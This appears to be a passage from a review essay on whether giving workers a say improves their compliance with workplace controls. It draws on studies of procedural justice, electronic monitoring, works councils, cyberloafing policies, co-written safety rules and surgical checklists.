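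The measure of theft is unusually good because it comes from the company's stock records rather than a survey, in which people who steal have every reason to lie. The comparison is weaker because each kind of explanation was given at only one plant, so a local habit could be mistaken for an effect, as at Harwood. A laboratory follow-up reduces this problem because the experimenter could treat people separately. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, a summary for psychology students, participants given a curt explanation of their pay took more than they were due more often than those given an extensive one. The laboratory setting was artificial, but the result is in the same direction as the one from the plants.

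These studies are fairly strong evidence that explanation can produce some of the effects people credit to participation. Much of the evidence concerns bad news that workers could not change, which is also where employers most need people to comply. None of the studies compares a full explanation with real influence over the ban or the pay cut. Smokers who had won a covered shelter outside might have accepted the ban more readily than smokers who were given even the fullest explanation.

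### How large is the average effect?

Experiments show the effects participation can have under chosen conditions, while meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give an idea of its usual effects. The meta-analytic results are much less impressive than Harwood's reputation suggests.

*Participation, Satisfaction, and Productivity* (Miller and Monge, 1986) combined 47 studies and found an average correlation of 0.34 between participation and satisfaction, and of 0.15 between participation and productivity. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in productivity. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 workers with above-average participation would also have above-average productivity, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. For satisfaction, the figure would be about 61.

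By 1994 there were 11 reviews of this research, and they seemed to disagree. In *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction* (1994), John Wagner reanalysed one of the more favourable reviews and compared it with the other ten. He concluded that all 11 supported the same finding, that participation can have statistically significant effects on performance and satisfaction, but that on average these effects are small enough to raise doubts about their practical importance.

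"Statistically significant" means only that chance alone would rarely produce a relationship this strong. A small effect can still be worth having if it costs little to achieve or prevents serious harm. But these averages give employers little reason to expect that consulting workers will transform compliance.

Even the small correlations may be too high. Many studies use the same questionnaire to ask workers how much say they have and how satisfied they are. A worker's mood may raise or lower both answers, so the answers will be correlated even if having a say does nothing for satisfaction. Researchers call this percept-percept inflation, because the study correlates two perceptions from the same person.

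The distortion can be as large as the effects in question. If participation had no effect on satisfaction, but mood accounted for a quarter of the variation in each set of answers, the two sets would still have a correlation of 0.25, which is higher than the average that Miller and Monge found for productivity. This may partly explain why participation appears to improve satisfaction more than productivity, since satisfaction is almost always measured by questionnaire, while productivity is often measured in other ways.

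Crampton and Wagner analysed 42,934 correlations from 581 articles on behaviour in organisations and found general evidence that correlations are inflated when both measures come from the same people. A closer analysis of 11,710 of them showed inflation in some relationships but not others, so they argued against dismissing all questionnaire research and called for checks in each area. Participation research needs this check, because a 1987 review by Wagner and Richard Gooding found markedly stronger relationships in studies that took both measures from the same people than in studies that did not.

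A more recent meta-analysis, *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007), covered 42 samples from 36 studies of quality circles, a form of participation in which small groups of workers meet regularly to identify and solve problems in their own work. On average, the effects were small for attitudes and moderate for job performance, the reverse of what Miller and Monge had found.

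Percept-percept inflation does not easily explain that pattern, because it should make the effect on attitudes look larger. The knowledge route explains it better. Members of a quality circle work on how to do the job, and a better method can raise output without improving their attitudes toward the firm. But the firms had chosen to run quality circles, and may have been improving their production in other ways at the same time. Following a control is also narrower than performing well, and none of these averages measures it directly.

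### When voice backfires

If being heard makes a decision seem fairer even after it has been made, a manager could hold a meeting, ignore everything people say and still benefit. Critics of participation have long suspected that this is its purpose. The political theorist Carole Pateman, in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), used the term "pseudo participation" for techniques that persuade employees to accept decisions management has already made. The experiments on voice strengthen her worry because they suggest that such techniques could work.

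The usual view is that sham consultation backfires. The psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who have a voice but keep getting bad outcomes judge the procedure less fair than if nobody had asked them. Being asked leads people to expect influence, and a person who has argued her case and lost cannot blame the outcome on the decision-maker not knowing her view.

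The frustration effect, in which voice makes people less satisfied with an unfavourable decision, requires particular conditions. In experiments that Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues reported in 1979, voice ordinarily made people more satisfied with such a decision, but it made them less satisfied when they learned that a peer also thought the decision unfair. Lind and Tyler, reviewing the evidence in 1988, considered the effect rare and associated it with procedures that people already had reason to distrust. Results continued to conflict, and *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) reviewed data that had called the role of voice into question.

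Suspicion also affects how people react when they are denied a say. *How do people do react to negative procedures?* (van Prooijen, van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants were given no chance to voice an opinion while the experimenter let someone else give theirs. Participants reacted worst when both the experimenter and the favoured person came from outside their own group, which gave them a reason to suspect bias. An employer who consults office staff about a warehouse rule could easily create the same situation.

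The frustration effect may well be more common at work than in laboratory experiments. A student in a one-hour session usually has no colleagues to talk to and no history with the experimenter. Agents in a call centre talk to each other, have seen earlier consultations come to nothing, and know that the firm benefits from the scores. Each of these differences should make disappointment more likely, although this is an inference from the experimental conditions, not a finding about call centres.

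The direct evidence from workplaces is thinner. *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, by Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel, reports a survey of 137 employees and 14 managers of a Dutch healthcare organisation about "pseudo voice", a chance to speak offered by managers who do not intend to consider what they hear. Employees who perceived more pseudo voice spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict.

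The abstract presents this as a causal chain from pseudo voice to silence to conflict, but a survey cannot establish that order. Conflict in a team may make people suspicious of their manager, and someone who has stopped speaking up will have few of her ideas adopted. Same-questionnaire inflation is also a problem here, because an unhappy employee may describe her manager, her own silence and her colleagues in equally negative terms.

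The managers' answers are harder to dismiss, because the managers admitted something unflattering. In her own summary of the study, de Vries reports that managers disregarded employees' input more often than employees suspected. Fourteen managers in one organisation are too few to show how common this is. But the finding undermines the argument that sham consultation is not in managers' interest, since a manager who ignores her staff without their noticing may never face a backlash.

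### Is honest consultation manipulation too?

A better reply to the charge of manipulation is that the benefit of being heard does not depend on deception. Pseudo participation deceives workers into thinking that their comments could change a decision. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke after the goal was fixed had no hope of changing it, but they still judged the procedure fairer than students with no voice did. A manager can likewise tell agents that the firm has already bought the scoring software, ask what they think of it, and treat them with respect.

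This protects honest consultation from the charge of lying, but it doesn't answer critics' second complaint, that respect and reasons can lead people to accept a worse deal than they could have got by bargaining. Harwood's union had this complaint, and the research above gives it some support, because explanations made smokers more accepting and a pay cut less provoking while the terms stayed the same. The managers in those cases may well have had good reasons, and workers are better off understanding a necessary pay cut than resenting it. But a warm and thorough explanation may also make poor reasons easier to accept. Workers need some way to check what managers tell them, which is a strong argument for having representatives with access to the figures.

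As at Harwood, a fall in grievances does not show whether workers got a better control or a worse deal. A researcher would have to check whether the control itself had changed and what workers gained or gave up.

### When the control is not open to negotiation

Employers have little choice about some controls. Data protection law may require the call centre to stop agents from opening the files of customers they are not serving, even if agents find this inconvenient. Asking agents whether they want the limit would then raise a hope that the firm cannot fulfil, which is the situation most likely to frustrate them.

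Based on the studies on explanation, the firm could instead announce that the limit is settled, explain the reasons in full and acknowledge the difficulties it will cause. Evidence from the smoking ban suggests that this will matter most to those who lose most, such as agents who handle several related accounts and now have to request access to each one. Explaining the limit to staff who never open a second file will probably change little.

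A fixed limit usually leaves choices about how to apply it, such as how fast a supervisor must answer a request for access. Agents know which calls will stall while they wait for an answer, and the experiment on task strategies suggests that their advice is most useful on complicated questions like this. If those details are fixed too, managers can still show respect by meeting with agents after the announcement, provided they do not present the meeting as a chance to change the rule.

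Explanation is less effective when the reasons are weak, and Harwood's doubtful story about two garments shows how much an employer risks by embellishing the facts. A security team may also have good reasons that it cannot share, because describing an attack in detail would help the next attacker. The firm then has to rely on the trust it has already earned, unless it can show the details in confidence to someone the workers have chosen. Even a good explanation will not win everyone over. After the best version of Greenberg's announcement, the heavy smokers had moved furthest toward accepting the ban, but they had also accepted it least at the start, and they still had to go eight hours without a cigarette.

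## Does a say over electronic monitoring change how workers react to it?

Electronic monitoring goes on every working day, and managers can find new uses for the data long after they have explained the old ones, whereas a pay cut or a smoking ban is a single decision they can explain once. In laboratory experiments, people who had a say found monitoring fairer and less intrusive, and some of those who could control the monitoring also did better work. A survey of German industrial workers found no sign that participative supervisors or influential works councils made monitoring less stressful, but it was too small to rule out such an effect. The main studies of cheating and loafing under monitoring tested fair treatment and fair rules rather than participation, so it is unclear whether having a say makes monitored workers more compliant.

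### How badly do workers react to monitoring?

On average, a say over monitoring could prevent only a small amount of harm. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73. The two must have drawn on many of the same studies, so their results are not independent. The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with its 95 per cent interval.

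| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or theft | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | No estimate |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | No estimate | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

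The figures from Ravid and colleagues are provisional because they come from an early version of the work they published in 2023 as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. This matters most for performance, where the early version found a small gain on core job tasks (0.11) but Siegel and colleagues found none, so an employer should not count on monitoring to raise output.

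A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress, but it is an average, and results differ widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.18. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between −0.07 and 0.29. Monitoring evidently adds a good deal of stress in some workplaces and none in others.

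Part of the difference seems to depend on how the data are used. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback, and no correlation when it didn't. An agent may hardly notice that the firm stores her calls until a score appears on her screen after each one. If so, influence over the scores may matter more to her than influence over the recording.

Neither team could test whether participation explains the rest. Ravid and colleagues list "target control" (workers' control over how and when they are monitored) among the features that should matter. They left it out of their comparison of monitored and unmonitored people because they saw no sound way to classify studies as high or low on it. The evidence on participation therefore has to come from individual studies.

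### Voice and control in the laboratory

Alge (2001), in *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice*, had temporary workers do computer tasks under different levels of surveillance. The experiment varied how relevant the monitored activities were to the job and whether workers had any input into the monitoring process. Workers saw the monitoring as less invasive and the procedure as fairer when it covered relevant activities and when they had input. The results cover workers' perceptions of the monitoring, not their job performance.

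Alge also examined why the procedure seemed fairer. How invaded people felt explained all of the connection between relevance and fairness, but only part of the connection between participation and fairness.

Suppose the call centre's software also records what agents say to each other between calls. Switching that off would make the system less intrusive and, going by Alge's results, fairer, even if the agents had no say in the decision. If they did have a say, they would probably consider it fairer still, as the respect explanation predicts. This analysis is weaker than the main comparison because the experimenter could assign relevance and participation but not feelings about privacy, and because the same people reported both privacy and fairness.

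Douthitt and Aiello (2001), in *The role of participation and control in the effects of computer monitoring*, studied having a voice separately from having control. Participants had either high or low voice and, independently of that, worked without monitoring, with monitoring, or with monitoring they could control. The tasks were complex, which matters because people who know they have an audience tend to do easy tasks better and difficult ones worse, a pattern psychologists call social facilitation.

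Participants with high voice thought the procedure was fairer. Among monitored participants, those with high voice were also more satisfied with the task than those with low voice. Performance depended on control rather than voice. Monitored participants did worse at the task unless they had control over the monitoring and had performed well at the outset.

So a manager who only asks agents for their views could end up with a happier team that still handles difficult calls worse than it would unmonitored. This evidence suggests that to protect performance, she would have to give agents some control over the monitoring. It is less clear why control helped. People who can limit monitoring may do better because they are monitored less, just as people who aren't monitored do better, or because knowing they can limit it puts them at ease, whether or not they do.

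The agents who most need protection from the effects of monitoring may benefit least from control over it. Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2018), in *Evidence-based recommendations for employee performance monitoring*, describe an earlier experiment in which monitoring 202 students on a data-entry task made the less skilled ones less productive and the more skilled ones more productive. A new agent who struggles with difficult calls is probably more like the less skilled students, but Douthitt and Aiello's clearest evidence that control protects people is for those who were already good at the task.

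Tomczak and colleagues describe a lawsuit that shows how much a worker can value a little control over monitoring. Intermex, an American money-transfer company, required Myrna Arias to install an app that tracked her location 24 hours a day. She asked for it to run only during working hours. Her manager refused, saying that clients might call at any time, and boasted that he could see how fast she was driving. Arias deactivated the app, the company fired her, and she sued for more than $500,000 in lost wages.

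Arias had a voice only in the sense that her manager heard her request, and she had no off switch for the tracking. In another study that Tomczak and colleagues cite, 208 students imagined working under location tracking and felt most invaded when they could not turn it off outside working hours. Arias's refusal also counts as non-compliance, although the dispute was over hours when she was not working.

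### Control over feedback

Not every kind of control makes monitoring seem fairer. *An examination of the effect of computerized performance monitoring feedback* (2005) reports an experiment that varied how much control 165 people had over the feedback they received, how constructive the feedback was, and whether it came from a supervisor or the computer. The researchers expected control over feedback to make the monitoring seem fairer, but it did not. Constructive feedback and feedback from a supervisor did.

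This is compatible with the 2001 experiments because control over feedback is a smaller concession than control over monitoring. An agent who can decide how she receives her scores still has no influence over which calls the software scores or what her manager does with the results, so she has little reason to think the system fairer.

The other two results fit the studies of explanation, in which a considerate manner helped even when people had no say. They also suggest a problem with call-scoring software, which is attractive partly because supervisors no longer have to review each call. If supervisors also stop discussing the results, workers may find monitoring harder to tolerate. In the experiment, people who thought the monitoring fairer also performed better and were more satisfied, so performance and satisfaction may suffer too.

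### A survey of 29 German organisations

*An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) looked for an effect of participation in real workplaces by surveying blue-collar workers in 29 organisations in south-west Germany. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one with the most favourable result.

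The sample is given as 365 workers in the abstract and 391 in the methods section. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who left more than a fifth of the answers blank, but later decided to keep everyone. The lower figure may be the number left after the planned exclusions, though the article does not explain the discrepancy. A difference of 26 people is unlikely to change the conclusions.

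Workers indicated which of 15 monitoring techniques their company used, such as tracking how fast they worked, and reported between five and six on average. Organisations whose workers reported more techniques also had more stressed workers. Each additional technique was associated with a stress score 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.18). Satisfaction and engagement showed no such pattern.

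Within the same organisation, workers who reported more monitoring were not clearly more stressed than their colleagues (estimate 0.05, interval −0.01 to 0.10), though this effect could easily be the same as the estimate between organisations. Other features of the work may also explain some of the gap between organisations. For example, a plant that tracks its workers' speed probably also sets a fast pace.

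Siegel and colleagues expected the link between monitoring and stress to be weaker with two kinds of participation, participative leadership (such as a supervisor who encourages workers to express ideas) and works council influence. Workers rated the council's influence by judging, for example, whether it stood up for their data security. The researchers found no reliable sign that either kind weakened the link.

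This result is weaker evidence against participation than it sounds, because the intervals are so wide. The connection between monitoring and stress was only 0.10 per technique. When the researchers compared organisations, one more point of participative leadership changed that connection by −0.06, with an interval of −0.27 to 0.14. A change of −0.10, which would cancel the connection completely, is well inside that interval, so the data are compatible with participative leadership removing all the extra stress and also with its making the stress worse. For works councils the interval was −0.24 to 0.30, which is equally uninformative.

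Participation might also make a job better in general without making monitoring easier to bear. Workers with more participative supervisors reported somewhat less stress (a correlation of −0.20) and much higher satisfaction (0.56). These correlations could be partly inflated because workers rated their supervisors, stress and satisfaction in the same questionnaire.

### Do influential works councils reduce monitoring?

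Siegel and colleagues also expected organisations with more influential works councils to have fewer monitoring techniques. In their results section, they report an estimate of 1.05, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.33, and interpret it as evidence that influential councils increase monitoring. In their discussion section, however, they conclude that councils had no influence on the amount of monitoring. The estimate supports this second conclusion, because its interval includes 1, the value that indicates no effect.

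The estimate comes from a Poisson model, which is used for counts. Its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so analysts often convert them into rate ratios. A rate ratio is the factor that multiplies the expected count when the predictor rises by one point, so a ratio of 1 means no change. If 1.05 is a rate ratio, one more point of council influence is associated with 5 per cent more techniques. The interval would then run from 16 per cent fewer to 33 per cent more, so there is no clear effect in either direction.

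The estimate of 1.05 is almost certainly a rate ratio. If it were the unconverted coefficient, the rate ratio would be e^1.05, or about 2.9, and an organisation with the average of 5.7 techniques would be expected to have about 16 if its council were one point more influential, but the list had only 15. Organisations with and without a works council also reported almost the same number of techniques, 5.8 and 5.6.

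Works councils may still have changed the monitoring in ways that the count missed. For example, a ban on using the data for discipline would not reduce the number of techniques. Workers could also answer "I don't know", which did not count towards the total, so a council that told them about a system they had never noticed would have increased reported monitoring.

Works councils may make workers more critical of monitoring. Workers in organisations with a council agreed more strongly that monitoring served to control them (an average of 2.61 on a five-point scale) than workers in organisations without one (2.06). Siegel and colleagues suggest that councils may give workers a more realistic picture of new technology than managers do. Alternatively, workers may be keener to elect a council where management is controlling. If the first explanation is right, representation can lower acceptance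 without making the monitoring any worse, and an employer who looked only at attitudes would wrongly conclude that representation had failed.

### Why the laboratory and the survey may disagree

The biggest difference is what counted as a say. In the experiments, people had input into the monitoring or control over it. The German survey measured whether supervisors were generally open to ideas and whether the works council seemed effective, and neither measure shows that workers helped choose any monitoring technique. Siegel and colleagues point out that managers two or three levels up may make such decisions, and that new employees usually join a company where the systems are already running. For this reason, they think the 2001 experiments barely transfer to real workplaces. But if workers in the survey had almost no say over monitoring, the survey could not show what happens when they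 do.

The studies also measured different reactions. The clearest laboratory effects were on fairness and privacy, which the survey did not measure. The survey's clearest effect was on stress, which laboratory sessions seem to reproduce poorly. In the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring was correlated with stress in field studies (r = 0.16) but not in laboratory studies. If monitoring causes no stress in a laboratory session, the experiment is unlikely to show that giving participants a say reduces it.

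German privacy law may also have reduced the differences that the survey was meant to detect. If the law already prevents the most intrusive monitoring, a good supervisor or works council can make less difference. All 29 organisations were in Germany, so comparing them cannot show the law's effect. Some of the workers who most disliked monitoring may also have quit before the survey.

Siegel and colleagues also suggest that earlier findings may have been partly false positives. Researchers often report that one factor changes the effect of another, and many such findings fail to replicate. This is a good reason to be cautious about Douthitt and Aiello's performance result, which depended on the combination of monitoring, control and ability. The effect of voice on fairness is better supported, because it appeared in both 2001 experiments and in earlier ones unrelated to monitoring.

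There is also some field evidence that fairness matters to acceptance. *Employee Reactions to Electronic Control-Systems* (Kidwell and Bennett, 1994), a study of 151 employees, found that perceived procedural fairness helped to explain employees' satisfaction with the systems that monitored them. As in the longer smoking-ban study, the favourable attitude may have come first.

### Cheating and loafing under monitoring

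Workers' attitudes to monitoring do not show whether they comply with it. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) examines monitoring and rule-breaking. Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* summarises the researchers' own account of two studies.

Researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were much more likely to take unscheduled breaks, ignore instructions, steal office supplies and deliberately work slowly. The survey could not show whether monitoring caused this behavior, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees and told half of them that they would be under digital surveillance as they worked. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat when given the opportunity.

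The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants tended to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for any misconduct, while unmonitored participants were more willing to take responsibility themselves. If that is right, an agent who knows that software checks every call may stop checking her own conduct.

Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. The team varied fairness by changing how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash reward they had expected. These changes differ because someone who cheats after losing a promised payment may just be taking back what she is owed. Greenberg's study of theft after a pay cut raised a similar possibility.

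The team advises employers to give staff some input into when surveillance is appropriate. This is a reasonable extension of the result, but nobody in the experiment had such input. Tomczak and colleagues likewise recommend letting employees voice their concerns, but the evidence they give for this is mainly about being informed. For example, in a survey of 537 online workers, those who did not know whether their employer monitored them reacted worst. Employers who follow either recommendation may well get better results, but they would be relying on evidence about respect and openness rather than participation.

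Henle, Kohut and Booth (2009), in *Designing electronic use policies to enhance employee perceptions of fairness*, studied rules against cyberloafing, the personal use of a company's internet and email during working hours. In two experiments, business students read a fictional company's policy and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale. In a third study, 113 employees taking an MBA course described their own employer's policy and how often they cyberloafed.

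The first experiment, with 129 students, compared policies that employees had to sign with policies that assumed their consent. Fairness ratings hardly differed, at 4.74 and 4.65. This is not surprising, because signing gives employees a formal role in a policy but no influence over it. Ratings were also no different when the company monitored only employees it suspected rather than everyone periodically.

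The second experiment, with 284 students, varied discipline and appeals. A policy that let employees appeal to higher management scored 4.84, compared with 4.47 without an appeal. Students also preferred fixed penalties, even zero tolerance, to punishment at a manager's discretion, so they seem to have cared more about consistency than leniency.

An appeal was the closest thing to participation that Henle and colleagues studied. It gives employees a say in their own case after a manager has accused them, but not in writing the rules. The researchers dropped a fairness question about whether employees could express their views on the policy, because the invented policy gave students too little information to answer it.

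Employees whose employers had formal penalties and appeals considered the policy fairer, but they did not report less cyberloafing. The correlation between perceived fairness and cyberloafing was only −0.07. With 113 people, the true correlation could be as strong as −0.25, so this result does not rule out an effect of fairness.

Periodic monitoring, which had made no difference to fairness, was associated with less cyberloafing. This seems to contradict the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, but that experiment compared surveillance with no surveillance and gave people an opportunity to cheat, while Henle and colleagues compared general monitoring with monitoring of suspects and relied on self-reports. Monitoring may also move personal browsing to other devices instead of stopping it. Siegel and colleagues point out in their meta-analysis that employees with smartphones can loaf without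 using the company's systems, so they may waste as much time as before even when the company's logs show no personal browsing.

The meta-analysis by Siegel's team found slightly more counterproductive behaviour under monitoring, with a correlation of 0.09 across 11 samples. This is only limited support for Thiel and colleagues, because the meta-analysis includes their own work on deviance and only one of the samples came from a laboratory. Most of the average therefore comes from surveys, which cannot rule out that misconduct led to monitoring.

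### Monitoring by algorithm

Much of this research predates software that can score a whole conversation. Half of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis were done in or before 2009, and the 2001 experiments used computer monitoring that was ordinary at the time. Agents can understand a count of their keystrokes, but they would find it much harder to say what should change in a model that rates their sympathy, unless someone could show them how it reached the rating. Having a say may therefore be less useful with newer systems, unless workers also get the information they need to participate effectively.

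*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) covers systems closer to those in use today. It reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. The survey examined how algorithmic surveillance affected trust, privacy concerns and perceived fairness, and whether workers complied or resisted. Repeated surveys are better than a single one at showing which change came first. However, the listed measures do not include participation, and crowdworkers are unlikely to have much of it, since they seldom have a supervisor to persuade or a works council to represent them.

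The German experiment on simulated algorithmic management let workers help design the system, but it did not show whether their say affected compliance. To show that, the researcher would have had to install the agreed design in some departments and a design chosen by managers in others, then compare how people worked under each.

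## Do workers follow safety rules better when they help to write them?

Unlike most electronic monitoring, safety rules protect workers or the people around them, but workers still break them, often with their supervisor's knowledge. If having a say improves compliance with any kind of control, it should improve compliance with safety rules.

Workers who help to write safety rules probably follow them more closely, mainly because the rules fit the work better. The evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons and interviews, not from experiments that gave some workers a part in writing a rule and then observed who followed it. The evidence that participation prevents injuries is even weaker. Two large randomised trials found no general reduction in pain, and other researchers could not reproduce the most influential British estimate of safety committees' effect.

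### Two views of a safety rule

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing views of rules. In the classical view, experts work out the safe way to do a job and impose it on the people who do it. The rules are fixed and meant to be complete, and any deviation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the other view, rules are local and change with the work. The operators are the experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

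Suppose a warehouse limits forklifts to 8 kilometres per hour, and a manager finds drivers doing 12. If she holds the classical view, she will send them for retraining, but if she holds the other view, she will ask why they speed. She may learn that they do it only in a fenced aisle where nobody walks, because they cannot otherwise unload a lorry in the time allowed. The limit was written for the crowded loading bay, and a driver could have told her before she issued it that it did not suit the aisle.

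Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which operators may fail either by sticking to a procedure they needed to adapt or by adapting it wrongly. The crew of Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, were working through a smoke checklist while fire spread above the cockpit ceiling. Investigators concluded that the aircraft could not have reached the runway even if the pilots had headed straight for it, but the pilots could not have known this. With a smaller fire, keeping to the checklist could have used up the time they needed to land.

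How often workers face this bind depends on how the rule is written. In 1998, Hale and Paul Swuste distinguished between rules that set a goal, rules that prescribe how to assess and manage a risk, and rules that prescribe an action, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a building site. Action rules are the easiest to check, and they spare workers from deciding under pressure. But they also have the most exceptions, because whoever writes them has to guess the circumstances in advance. Workers' knowledge should therefore be most valuable for action rules.

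Research on why people break rules gives some support to this. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending the rules*, identify four factors that predict whether someone is likely to do so:

- expecting that the work cannot get done otherwise
- feeling experienced enough to manage without the procedure
- seeing opportunities for short cuts
- poor planning, which leaves people to solve problems as they arise

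Helping to write safety rules could reduce workers' need to bend them, since workers can point out which rules are impossible to follow. It is less likely to change how confident experienced workers are in their own ability. Managers who choose their most skilled staff to help write a rule may even be choosing the people most confident that they don't need it.

### Where users enter the rule-making cycle

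In a companion paper, Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that takes something from both views. An organisation keeps an explicit set of rules, as on the classical view, but expects them to need constant correction. Since most organisations already have rules, the cycle can start with how people use the existing ones. In condensed form, it looks like this:

| Stage | What the organisation does | Where users come in |
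|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Finds out how people use the rule | They tell supervisors where they depart from it and why |
| Evaluate | Decides whether the fault lies in the rule or in the practice | They explain what the rule gets wrong |
| Act | Enforces a good rule, and rewrites or scraps a bad one | They propose changes |
| Analyse | Identifies the hazards of the task and decides whether it needs a rule | They describe how the job is really done |
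| Draft and test | Writes the rule, tries it out and approves it | They help to write it and try it |
| Train | Teaches the rule and its exceptions | They learn when to adapt it and when to stop and ask |

Hale and Borys think that users matter more in keeping rules up to date than in writing them. A one-off workshop would miss most of the benefit, because a rule that fits the work now may not fit it after a new machine arrives. In their scheme, users talk regularly with first-line supervisors, who take the matter to technical, safety and legal experts. Users do not have the final say, so in the terms used for other controls, this is consultation with some joint design, well short of co-determination.

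The monitoring stage is hard for workers because they have to admit that they break rules. The Federation of Norwegian Industries (2025) acknowledges this in its guide for employers, and argues that the people who do a job know best where the problems are, but that leaders hear about those problems only if they have earned trust. The guide is advice from an employers' body, so it shows what Norwegian industry now recommends but is not evidence that the recommendation works.

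The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires merchant shipping companies to run a safety management system that relies on crews to report problems and help assess risks. Syamantak Bhattacharya's *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, a qualitative study first published in 2012, found that managers and seafarers understood the use of the Code very differently, and that in practice the Code fell well short of its purpose. He identified seafarers' lack of participation in managing safety as the critical factor. Seafarers whose next contract depends on the company have little reason to report that they ignored a procedure.

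Official advice goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. Hale and Borys offered their framework for testing in the field, so it is a reasoned proposal, not a finding. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a British professional body, nevertheless published guidance based on the same work in January 2013. Personnel Today's *IOSH publishes guidance on creating health and safety rules* (2013) describes the guidance as having nine steps. In the trade magazine HSM's *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces*, Hale says the aim was to reduce the number and complexity of rules without exposing people to more risk. *Management of safety rules* (Hale, Heijer and Koornneef, 2003) had noted how little was written about managing safety rules well, given how central the rules are to preventing accidents. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive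 (HSE), also advises employers in *Human factors* to develop procedures that the workforce "owns".

### Crews that rewrote their procedures

Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad (2008), in *Reducing the Gap Between Procedures and Practice*, studied an effort to bring written procedures closer to the work on ships that supply Norwegian oil platforms. People who used the procedures helped to rewrite them in a simpler form. The researchers judged the intervention a success, largely because of what crews reported about using the procedures.

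Participation may make such self-reports less reliable. A sailor who helped to write a procedure may be more embarrassed to admit that he ignores it, so part of the reported improvement could come from sailors' reluctance to admit violations.

Rewriting a rule can also raise compliance without changing what anyone does. Suppose a procedure requires crews to secure cargo in a certain order, and 60 crews out of 100 follow it while 40 use a different order. If a new procedure permits both, compliance rises from 60 to 100 per cent. This is an improvement if the second order is safe, because crews no longer have to hide what they do and managers know how the work is done. But if that order is dangerous, the new procedure has approved an unsafe practice. Researchers therefore have to compare what crews do before and after the change, as well as how closely they follow the rule.

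The intervention also had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened on similar ships that kept their old procedures. A wider safety programme on vessels working for a Norwegian oil company illustrates why this matters. Solem and Kongsvik (2013), in *Facilitating cultural change*, report that injuries and collisions with platforms fell considerably after the programme began in 2001. Surveys held every second year also showed that crews came to trust the oil company more. But the company had asked for help because injuries and collisions had been rising. Because accident counts fluctuate, an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. Solem and Kongsvik say that it is difficult to relate the improvement to the programme.

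The oil company ConocoPhillips makes a stronger claim on similar evidence. In 2013 it set up a team of skilled offshore workers and leaders in Norway to review the requirements for crane work and for isolating equipment before maintenance. The team found the requirements complex and open to interpretation, and simplified them. According to *Building a safety focused culture*, this effort helped the Norwegian operation achieve its safest year yet in 2018. This is weak evidence because it covers a single year, five years after the team was set up, and comes from the company itself.

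These cases also have the same problem as the Harwood experiment, because the new rules were both simpler and partly written by the workers. A good editor working alone might have achieved much of the same result by shortening the procedures. To separate the two effects, a company would need to give some ships' crews simplified procedures that they had no part in writing, and let other crews write their own. *Participatory safety barrier analysis*, which describes how employees can help to examine the defences against a collision between ship and platform, notes that safety researchers have given little attention to employee participation.

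### Surgical checklists, adapted and mandated

Surgery provides far more data, because hospitals count operations, complications and deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include checking who the patient is and whether they have had antibiotics.

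*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the introduction of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. A local team introduced the checklist in each hospital and adjusted it to the way staff there worked. The death rate fell from 1.5 per cent among 3,733 patients before the introduction to 0.8 per cent among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

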